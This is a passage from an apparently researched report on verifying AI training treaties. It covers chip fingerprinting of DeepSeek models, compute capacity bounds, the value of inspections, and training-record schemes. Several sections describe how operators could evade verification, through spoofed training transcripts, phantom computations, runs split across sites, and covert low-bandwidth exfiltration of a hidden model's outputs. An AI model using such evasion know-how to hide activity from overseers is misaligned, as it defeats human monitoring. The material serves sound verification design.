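If the story is true, the inspections may still have been accurate, because the servers would have been moved after the inspectors found them at the right address. Nvidia's statement could be true whether or not the smuggling happened. A second visit to each site could have revealed that servers had been moved, though not where they went.

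In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The story, carried by The Telegraph India as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, says the official expected DeepSeek to remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. China's embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" without addressing whether DeepSeek had the chips, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

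DeepSeek released its V4 models in April. In November the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a report by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Anybody with the right hardware can check its evidence. DePue's method needs only the published weights from the developer, and it recovers more about the hardware than the tests of finished models described earlier.

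Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. A chip divides this job among its processing units, and the number of units determines where each value lands. In DePue's simplified example, reported in Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 units fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 units fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Some weights, such as those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training text, keep their original values. An analyst who finds the seed and layout that reproduce those values has identified the type of chip.

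DePue ran ordinary software on a Blackwell B300 and reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. An H100 reproduced the surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had said it trained on Hopper chips. Neither chip reproduced the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. Unemployment Labs also reports that the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named it. V4-Pro matches a different Blackwell product, the GB200 or GB300. DePue could not completely rule out specially configured AMD chips for V4-Pro, but considers them very unlikely.

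This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells by the time it started training V4-Flash. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek used them for the whole run, because the fingerprint comes from the very start of training. The weights don't prove that DeepSeek continued on the same machines, though that is the obvious reading.

The fingerprint also cannot distinguish a chip in Inner Mongolia from an identical one in Malaysia. According to Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, and Chinese companies commonly use data centers there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports American officials' concern that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries.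 Unemployment Labs therefore says that its findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek gained access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls.

The smuggling account fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. The B200 and B300 that match V4-Flash commonly come in eight-chip servers like those in the December report. Unemployment Labs estimates that the V4-Flash run needed 1,000 to 1,500 chips, or fewer than 200 such servers. Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips, which are much harder to dismantle and move discreetly. The chips for V4-Pro may therefore have been rented abroad, smuggled by a different route, or bought legally by a foreign subsidiary.

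The American government could support its claim about Inner Mongolia by publishing shipping documents, intercepted messages or photographs from inside the building, but this would expose its sources. A satellite image alone would not be enough, because it can't show which chips are inside. If DeepSeek used a data center abroad for V4, it could largely answer the accusation about that model by producing a lease and the provider's bills. Proving that it has no Blackwells anywhere in China would be far harder, since it would have to open every site and account for all its computing. Its silence is therefore weak evidence against it. An innocent company might also prefer not to identify a provider that Washington could then pressure.

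The fingerprint could help the inspector in the opening case if she found an unexplained model on the site's storage. If the model's starting values came from a Blackwell and the site had only ever owned H100s, she would have reason to think the run began somewhere else. If they matched the site's own chips, they would also match the chips in every other data center that uses the same type. DePue has published his method, so a developer that wants to hide its hardware is unlikely to leave the pattern in its next model.

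## What one inspection can establish, with worked numbers

An inspector who arrives months after a suspected training run will probably find no file or record that settles whether it happened, unless the operator was careless. She can still calculate the most computing the site could have done in the period, and estimate how much finding nothing should reduce her suspicion. Both calculations are short but need numbers she may not have.

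### The capacity bound

The European Commission (2025) writes the hardware-based estimate of a training run's compute, C, as

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the utilization, the share of that speed achieved. A developer enters the figures for a run it has carried out. An inspector can instead enter the most chips the site could have had and the longest time they could have run, which gives an upper limit on the computation the site did.

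An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training. At an assumed utilization of 35 percent, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. If inspectors came once a year, the operator could fit eleven such runs between visits, so counting the chips would not help them rule one out.

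At 35 percent utilization, a site with 5,000 H100s performs 1.75 × 10^18 operations per second. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, that comes to about 5.5 × 10^25 operations, just over half the threshold of 10^26. If that utilization is right and the site never had more than 5,000 such chips during the year, it could not have carried out a run of that size by itself.

### Checking the formula against published runs

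Meta has released enough information about its Llama 3.1 405B model to test the formula. The training run used 30.84 million H100-hours, which at 35 percent utilization gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained the model's 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per weight per token gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 3 percent.

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same 16-bit speed. At 35 percent of peak speed, the formula gives 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 uses 37 billion weights on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

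These checks show that two skilled teams achieved about 35 percent, but another team might do better. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware, and that about 50 percent is already common in training. The choice makes a large difference to what an inspector can exclude:

| Utilization | 5,000 H100s in a year | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP | Largest site that stays below 10^26 for a year |
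|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 5.5 × 10^25 | 33 days | 9,100 H100s |
| 50 percent | 7.9 × 10^25 | 23 days | 6,300 H100s |
| 90 percent | 1.4 × 10^26 | 13 days | 3,500 H100s |
| 100 percent | 1.6 × 10^26 | 12 days | 3,200 H100s |

At utilization above 63 percent, the site with 5,000 chips could have crossed the threshold. Shavit assumes that training uses every operation a chip can perform, so that his scheme does not miss an unusually efficient violator. On that assumption, about 4,030 H100s could complete a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. An inspector certifying that a run was impossible should also assume the highest plausible utilization, not a typical one. At 90 percent, she could clear a site with 3,500 H100s but not one with 5,000.

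The number format also affects the count. An H100 performs 8-bit floating-point operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, and measured against the peak speed for that format, it achieved only about 17 percent. If a treaty copied the Commission's rule and an operator achieved 35 percent of the 8-bit peak, 5,000 chips would perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations in a year.

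The bound is too high in one respect, which is the safer error for a verifier. Training software often repeats some calculations to save memory, and the Commission lets developers leave the repeats out of their totals. The chips may therefore have performed more operations than count toward the threshold.

### Chips that left before the visit

The inspector counts the chips on one day, but the formula needs the number for the whole period. If the number changes during that period, the Commission's method is to apply the formula to each part separately and add the results.

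At 35 percent utilization, the site with 5,000 chips falls short of 10^26 operations by 4.5 × 10^25. Another 16,500 H100s working there for 90 days would make up the difference, and the operator could remove them before the inspector arrived. However, the extra chips would add about 23 megawatts to the site's power use during those 90 days, on top of the 7 megawatts the original 5,000 need. The electricity company's records would show the increase, unless the operator had generated the power itself.

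The site's power supply can therefore help confirm the chip count. If the site's grid connection could never deliver more than 7 megawatts, and inspectors find no generators or hidden cables, the site could not have run many more than 5,000 H100s at full load. This limit is approximate because the power needed per chip depends on the cooling and on how hard the chips work.

Serial numbers are less useful for this purpose. Manufacturers often burn one into each chip, and Shavit proposes that inspectors check it to confirm that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. An inspector can also match the numbers with invoices to learn when the chips in the building were delivered, but she cannot learn about a chip that has gone unless its number appears in some other record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips and then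 install cameras to ensure that none leave, but the cameras can only cover the time after that first visit.

### Several sites working together

The same report warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. At 35 percent utilization, two such sites would reach 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year with no loss from linking them. If slow connections reduced their output by a quarter, two sites would fall short at 8.3 × 10^25, but three would reach 1.2 × 10^26. An inspector who correctly found that no site had done the run alone would have missed the violation.

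Some of the work does not need a fast connection. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including outputs the developer throws away. A second site could generate this data by ordinary inference and send it over as files. Its operator could truthfully say the site had never trained anything, although its compute would count toward the total.

To rule out a training run split across sites, inspectors would have to count every chip the party controls, which they could only do for a party with few chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as fast as the H100, 1 percent of them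 could together complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

### How the threshold changes the answer

*How to Catch a GPU* also compares the thresholds in treaty proposals. Four of the proposals would prohibit training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, the largest site an inspector could clear for a full year has about 91,000 H100s under the highest limit and 91 under the lowest.

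A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container that needs no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Under the lowest limit, those chips could complete a prohibited run in a year. A stricter limit may be the better policy, but under it inspectors can clear fewer sites by counting chips, and a violator has more places to hide.

### Subtracting the work the operator can prove

For a site with 100,000 chips, the capacity bound is useful only if the inspector can subtract legitimate work from it. The chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 79 million of them at 35 percent utilization. For the inspector to rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for at least 91 percent of the year's chip-hours. If a violator could reach 90 percent utilization, the run would need only 31 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account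 for more than 96 percent.

Even if the operator can prove what it computed, the inspector still has to estimate how many chip-hours the computation took. Suppose the operator proves that it carried out a permitted run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would have taken 397 million chip-hours at 35 percent utilization, or 278 million at 50 percent. If the inspector assumes 35 percent and the operator actually achieved 50, she attributes 119 million more chip-hours to the run than it used, which is more than enough for a prohibited run.

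Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that the operator did its declared work efficiently. This prevents the operator from hiding a run by exaggerating how slow its software was. But an honest operator whose software ran at 35 percent would then have 119 million chip-hours it could not explain. To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help operators reach the assumed efficiency, and possibly charge them for the help, since efficient software lowers their electricity bills.

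### What finding nothing is worth

When the capacity bound cannot rule out a violation at a site, the inspector has to search it. The more likely the search was to find a violation if there had been one, the more finding nothing should reassure her.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sites that look as suspicious as this one carried out a prohibited run, so each has a 20 percent chance of being guilty before the search. A search that detects 90 percent of violations exposes 180 of the guilty sites and misses 20. Inspectors also find nothing at the 800 innocent sites, so 20 of the 820 sites where they find nothing are guilty, or about 2.4 percent. A search that detects only 5 percent of violations exposes 10 guilty sites and misses 190, so 190 of the 990 sites where inspectors find nothing are guilty, or about 19 percent.

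The general formula, with p for the suspicion before the search and d for the detection probability, is

suspicion after finding nothing = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

It assumes that the search never produces false evidence against an innocent site. The result also depends on the starting suspicion, which governments may not agree on:

| Suspicion before the search | After a search that detects 5 percent | After one that detects 50 percent | After one that detects 90 percent |
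|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.8 percent | 2.6 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 19 percent | 11 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 49 percent | 33 percent | 9 percent |

An inspector could report what she searched and how likely the search was to detect a violation, and let each government apply that to its own starting suspicion. This would be wiser than signing a statement that there is a 2.4 percent chance of a violation, which a government that began with a 50 percent suspicion would reject. A search that finds nothing would need a detection probability of at least 79 percent to lower a suspicion of 20 percent to below 5 percent, and 96 percent to lower it to below 1 percent.

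### Why more searches may not help much

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that no single verification method is foolproof, and suggest combining several so that they cover each other's weaknesses. This works well if the methods fail independently. Ten independent searches that each detected 5 percent of violations would together detect 40 percent. If all ten found nothing, a 20 percent suspicion of a violation would fall to 13 percent.

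However, an operator that carefully erases its logs is also likely to brief its staff and keep the model elsewhere. Suppose half of violators are careless and half are careful, and a search detects 90 percent of the careless ones but only 5 percent of the careful ones. A search then detects 47.5 percent of violators overall, so one that finds nothing lowers a 20 percent suspicion to 11.6 percent. A second unsuccessful search lowers it only to 10.2 percent, rather than the 6.4 percent it would reach if the two searches were independent, because most violators missed by the first search are careful and the second will probably miss them too.

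The calculation is the same if the inspector does not know how well her search works. If she thinks it equally likely that her methods detect 90 percent or 5 percent of violations, repeating them barely helps. A different kind of evidence, such as the electricity company's records or testimony from an employee who has since left the country, would help more, especially if the operator could not have dealt with it in the same way.

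### Where the detection probabilities would come from

The 90 and 5 percent figures are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured how often a single late visit to a data center would reveal a past training run.

In some designs, the inspector can calculate the probability of detecting a past run. Shavit gives the example of an owner with 100,000 H100s, about 4 percent of which spent a year on a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Under his scheme for logging snapshots of the weights, nearly every chip involved in the run would carry evidence of it, so an inspector who examined one chip at random would have about a 4 percent chance of finding that evidence. If she examined 60, her chance of finding it on at least one would be 1 − 0.96^60, or about 91 percent. Shavit also estimates that about 60 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of detection. Today's chips keep no such logs, so the probability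 is close to zero however many she examines.

In other cases, researchers can test a method on known examples. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a classifier that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found all the sites in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. This measured detection rate applies to finding data centers, not past training runs, and comes from a small sample of sites whose owners were not necessarily hiding them.

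The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues are closer to the inspector's problem. At the 87 percent detection rate they found for the best-disguised runs, a day with no alarm would lower the estimated probability of a hidden run from 20 percent to about 3 percent, provided the meter was in place during the run. But the main training run in the simulated data center accounted for 90 percent of the AI work's peak power. A hidden run on a tenth of a large site's chips would produce a weaker signal, and the detection rate might be much lower.

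An inspectorate could measure the detection rate for late visits by staging exercises. One team would carry out a real training run at a test site and clean up as a violator would. Months later, a second team would inspect that site and several innocent ones without knowing which was which. If the inspectors detected 18 runs out of 20, the estimated rate would be 90 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. An unsuccessful search would therefore reduce an initial suspicion of 20 percent to somewhere between 0.3 and 7 percent. A government determined to hide a run might also put more effort into hiding it than the test team did.

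We cannot estimate the missing detection rate from past violations, because nobody knows how many went undetected. Baker and colleagues offer no detection rates for whistleblowers, interviews or national intelligence either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring that could detect active deception. The scale's creators consider this level not yet feasible.

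For now, the probability that a late visit detects a run is a judgment. It could be high if the operator was careless, or if the operator had only a few days' warning and many people knew about the run. If the operator had eight months to erase its files and move the model, a probability near 5 percent seems much more realistic than one near 90.

### What the inspector could sign

Suppose the site in the opening case has 10,000 H100s and the treaty took effect a year ago. The chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations since then at 35 percent utilization, or 2.8 × 10^26 at 90 percent, so the inspector cannot exclude a run above 10^26 operations. She could sign a statement giving the number of chips she counted, the most they could have computed under stated assumptions, and the records she examined. She could include in it that she found no sign of a prohibited run, but she could not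 responsibly add that the site had complied.

The table sorts the claims she might want to make. If the stated conditions hold, a claim is provable when a successful visit could establish it directly, and boundable when she could put a limit on it.

| Claim | After one visit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The site held this many chips on the day of the visit | Provable | Access to every room, and checks of serial numbers |
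| The operator gave a false account of its equipment | Provable, if records conflict | Chip counters, invoices or power records that the operator cannot explain |
| The site's storage holds an undeclared model | Provable, if inspectors find one | The file itself, which does not show where the training happened |
| The site carried out a prohibited run | Provable, if enough evidence survives | Logs or checkpoints that agree with other records and with what staff say |
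| The chips performed no more than this many operations in the past year | Boundable | The number of chips throughout the year, and the highest plausible utilization |
| The site did not perform a run of 10^26 FLOP by itself in the past year | Boundable, up to about 3,500 H100s | The same, with 16-bit arithmetic and 90 percent utilization |
| The site did no more than this much undeclared work | Boundable | Proof of the declared work, and an estimate of how efficiently the chips did it |
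| The chance of a violation is now below this percentage | Boundable | A measured detection probability, and an agreed starting suspicion |
| A site with 100,000 chips carried out no prohibited run | Not provable | Proof of what the chips were doing for more than nine-tenths of the year |
| The chips were only answering queries eight months ago | Not provable | Trustworthy records from that time |
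| The site contributed nothing to a run at another site | Not provable | Records from every site that might have taken part |
| The country carried out no prohibited run | Not provable | An account of every chip it controls, including hidden ones |

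## Recording a run so that it can be checked later

For future training runs, the operator and verifier can agree to record evidence while the chips are working, so that later inspections don't depend on whatever the operator kept. In most designs, the operator commits to its data during the run, stores the data itself, and must later reveal whichever parts the verifier picks. The designs differ in who makes the record and where, and these choices determine what kinds of cheating the verifier can detect.

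### Fixing data without revealing it

The fingerprints that operators hand over as commitments are usually cryptographic hashes, which a standard formula can compute from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with that hash. Suppose an operator sends the verifier the 32-byte hash of a 12-terabyte checkpoint in March. The verifier can't learn anything useful about the weights from the hash. If the operator hands over the checkpoint in November, the verifier can recompute the hash and, if it matches, conclude that no weight has changed since March.

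The operator can also arrange the hashes so that it can reveal just one small part of a file. It hashes the file in pieces, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. For a billion numbers the tree has about 30 levels, so the operator can prove that one number belongs to the file by supplying that number and about 30 hashes.

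A commitment shows that the data existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the data is true, because an operator can also hash a false log. The verifier still needs a way to connect the committed data to what the chips did.

### Snapshots from inside the chip

In Shavit's 2023 design, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) takes snapshots at random moments during training. It pauses the chip, copies the chip's part of the weights, called a shard, to storage that the operator controls, and hashes the shard. It then either writes the hash into memory that only the firmware can alter, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in false weights just beforehand.

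In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip that trains for a month would take three on average, and the chance that it takes at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent.

A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs will practically never produce the same one. But an inspector can't learn the run's length or purpose from a shard alone. The operator therefore keeps a training transcript for each run, containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints saved along the way. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the operator has to produce the matching shard and a transcript that would lead to it. A prohibited run would leave hashes on the chips even if the operator didn't declare it, and the operator would have to reveal the run, invent a transcript, or refuse to answer. Shavit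 compares refusing to answer to a company refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which is itself an indication of guilt.

Inspectors also need a list of chips to sample from. Shavit proposes that a group of governments count the chips at the factories, follow them through packaging and shipping, and record each chip's owner in a directory. This looked feasible in 2023 because fewer than two dozen factories could make such advanced chips. If there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips, which would require about twice as many inspectors if the chips were as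 fast as those in the estimate.

The design can miss runs that end just above the threshold. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the threshold. The verifier can correct for this by setting the threshold at half the legal limit.

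A more serious gap is that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognize training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor, and an operator planning a prohibited run would use the others.

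### Re-running part of a training run

Checking a transcript by repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run did. Shavit instead adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling disputes about who trained a model. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, then picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, W_i, trains for k steps on the recorded data, and compares its own result, W′_(i+k), with the recorded checkpoint, W_(i+k). It accepts the segment if

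‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε,

meaning that the distance between the two sets of weights is less than a tolerance ε. The tolerance is necessary because chips add numbers in slightly different orders each time, so even an honest repetition drifts away from the original.

Checking the starting weights prevents a simple form of cheating. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer who trains a model on privately scraped data and then continues on the trust's data. Every segment of the second stage would pass verification. Under a compute threshold, an operator could similarly report only the last part of a prohibited run, as if it were a separate small run. Shavit suggests requiring the operator to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known program, so that the verifier can regenerate them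 exactly. DePue used the same property to identify DeepSeek's chips from the starting values that survived in its models.

Proof-of-learning relies on the assumption that inventing a false training history for a model would take at least as much work as training it. Other researchers soon published attacks, known as spoofing, that got around the original checks. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a spoofed transcript reaches the same final model through different data, so the developer seems both to have trained on certain examples and not to have trained on them. If a treaty banned training on virology papers, for example, a developer that had broken the ban could use a convincing spoof as evidence that it had complied.

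*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed several tests that together address all the attacks published by then. The verifier can plot how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and look for outliers in the model's error over the course of training. A history assembled from real and invented pieces is likely to show a jump where they join. A model also briefly fits the data it has just seen better than other data, so if the transcript lists certain documents just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should fit them unusually well.

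These tests assume that the verifier sees the entire transcript, including the data and the weights, which no leading developer would hand to a rival government. Shavit proposes running the checks on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator would first hand over only hashes of the files, then load the files themselves inside the cluster, where software would confirm that they match the hashes.

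A treaty violator would also be a stronger opponent than the forgers in the proof-of-learning papers. It knows the true history of the run, and it may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost. Shavit calls this harder version of the problem proof-of-training-transcript and leaves it open. But the operator must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some of them secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. The verifier could also require a commitment to the data and settings before training starts, when the operator can't know what weights later snapshots will contain. Such an early commitment doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

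### Records of work that never ran

A transcript can pass every re-execution test and still mislead the verifier about what the chips were doing. Suppose an operator completed a permitted run before monitoring began and kept all the checkpoints. This year it commits to those records as though the work were new, while its chips carry out a prohibited run. The verifier re-runs 300 segments and all of them match, because the records describe real arithmetic. The commitments prove that the operator had the data by the time it handed over the hashes, but not which chips did the arithmetic or when.

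Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a trainer who produces all the commitments can fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence from a source the operator doesn't control, such as a device that records signals from the chips while they work. The power sensors described earlier could help by showing whether the chips were training at the times the transcript gives.

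In Shavit's design, the firmware records the run, so the verifier has to trust the company that writes the firmware. A rival government would find that hard, and Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker could collude with an operator to disable the logging. The two main designs from 2026 do the recording on the network cables instead.

### Network taps

Network taps copy the data passing through a cable, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes fitting them to every cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and presents the design as a working draft for others to criticize.

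Each tap hashes all the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting it. The tap's logic is simple and fixed, so an attacker has little to reprogram. An optical splitter sends the hashes to the operator and the verifier at the same time. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets, and the verifier stores them with its own record of when they arrived. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it exactly, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job.

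The verifier can issue a challenge at any later date by naming some of the stored hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers in its own building. Three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation and compare their answers. If everything matches, the sealed computers release only a confirmation of the hashes that passed.

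The fast chips that re-run the calculation don't have to be trustworthy. A simple, secure device sends them the inputs but withholds the result the operator claimed, then compares the two results itself. A compromised chip could not fake a match without doing the calculation, because it would not have the claimed result to copy.

This arrangement makes a late visit much more useful. The verifier already has the hashes, so the operator can't alter the records without being detected, and if data is missing, the operator fails the challenge. An inspector today can learn little from an empty disk, but here it becomes evidence of a violation, provided that the treaty requires the operator to keep the data.

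A prohibited run would also be hard to carry out without moving large amounts of data across the perimeter. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up about 30 terabytes at two bytes each, and a finished model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. Sending either through the tap would create traffic that the operator has to account for in the manifest. An operator might try to get data out by radio, sound or power lines. Cankaya doesn't claim to block such channels completely, but aims to hold them below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out the two-terabyte model would take about 500 years. But that is fast enough to carry text, so an operator could leave a hidden model inside and smuggle out its answers.

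Taps suit inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer queries without the rest of the data center, so a few taps can cover its outside connections. In a large training run, all the chips exchange results at every step, so the perimeter must either surround the whole cluster or include taps on the internal network, which carries far more data. Cankaya expects that those taps would have to record random samples of the traffic. Engineers don't yet know whether optical splitters work reliably at the speeds involved.

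### How many segments to check

Re-running everything the taps recorded would need as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. Let f be the fraction of recorded segments that are false and k the number the verifier checks. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, so all k are honest with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

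1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 percent of segments are false, 300 random checks miss them all with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the verifier catches the operator about 95 percent of the time. At the same 1 percent rate, 300 checks work as well on ten million segments as on ten thousand.

| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1 percent are false | Chance of detection if 0.1 percent are false |
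|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.996 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | Almost 100 percent | 95 percent |

The legal threshold determines how small a fraction of a site's chip-hours the verifier needs to detect. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 9 percent of a year's chip-hours at 35 percent utilization. If the operator hides the run behind false records, and each segment covers the same number of chip-hours, checking 32 segments gives a 95 percent chance of detection. At 90 percent utilization, the run takes only 3.5 percent of the chip-hours, and the verifier needs 84 checks for the same chance of detection. At the same utilization, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require about 850 checks.

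These figures assume that re-execution exposes every false segment it examines. If it exposes only half of them, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of detecting a record in which 1 percent of the segments are false. If the operator has a spoof that the test can't detect, more checks won't help.

The same formula gives the chance of a false alarm when the operator is honest. If 1 percent of honest segments fail to reproduce because of faults, an audit of 300 segments will raise at least one false alarm 95 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would suffer roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, and that a single one looks the same as deliberate alteration. Cankaya argues that the two sides need to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches. Without such a procedure, violators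 could blame malfunctions, or false accusations could destroy the treaty.

Sampling is also poor at finding a single falsified step. If the verifier checks 1,000 steps out of 100,000, it will almost certainly detect an operator who falsified 1 percent of them, but it has only a 1 percent chance of detecting one who falsified a single step. This hardly matters for a compute threshold, since one step is a negligible part of a run, but it would matter more for a rule that banned particular training data.

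### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-execution requires the verifier's equipment to handle the operator's secrets, even if only in a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would avoid this. For example, an operator could prove that applying a certain update rule to one set of committed weights and a committed batch of data produces another set of committed weights. The verifier would see only the commitments and the proof.

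Producing such proofs takes far more computing than the work they describe. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. For inference, proving only a sample of requests makes this practical. If 100 of 200,000 chips produced proofs for models of that size, then after a day without a failed proof, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules.

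Training is harder to prove because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, it often involves randomness, and it is orders of magnitude more complex, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Researchers have therefore started with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on. One system takes about 250 seconds to prove one such update to a model with 13 billion weights. Baker and colleagues estimated that applying existing techniques to full training would multiply its cost by roughly 500,000.

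Some methods that researchers call proofs of training avoid this overhead by proving a model's score instead of how it was trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation needed for these proofs doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this approach to language models, with a proof that covers the committed weights, the evaluation text and the claimed score. Such a proof could help enforce a limit on a model's performance, but not a compute threshold, because it doesn't cover the amount of arithmetic that produced the weights.

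Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to prove that training followed a declared procedure, but only for randomly chosen parts of it. Before the run, the operator commits to a description of the model and training procedure, the dataset, and the starting weights. The verifier then picks random examples from the dataset, and the operator runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure. The operator can't prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which examples the verifier will choose.

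During the run, the chips hash six arrays of intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step, and taps hash the messages between servers. The verifier can challenge any step by asking about randomly chosen entries in one of the arrays. The operator loads the weights it saved for that step, repeats the calculation, and proves that the entries match the commitments and follow from the declared arithmetic. Entries that crossed the network must also match the tap's hashes. If 1 percent of an array is wrong, the probability that checking 4,605 of its entries misses the error is 0.99^4605, or about 10^(−20).

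The proofs can also enforce a compute limit. Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit the operator committed to. An operator could try to cheat by training on more data than it declared. If it used ten times as much, nine steps in ten would contain undeclared data, and two random checks would find it 99 percent of the time. If it used twice as much, the verifier would need seven checks to reach the same detection rate. The verifier could detect extra steps by comparing the number of exchanges the taps recorded with the number of steps declared.

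### What the zero-knowledge design would cost

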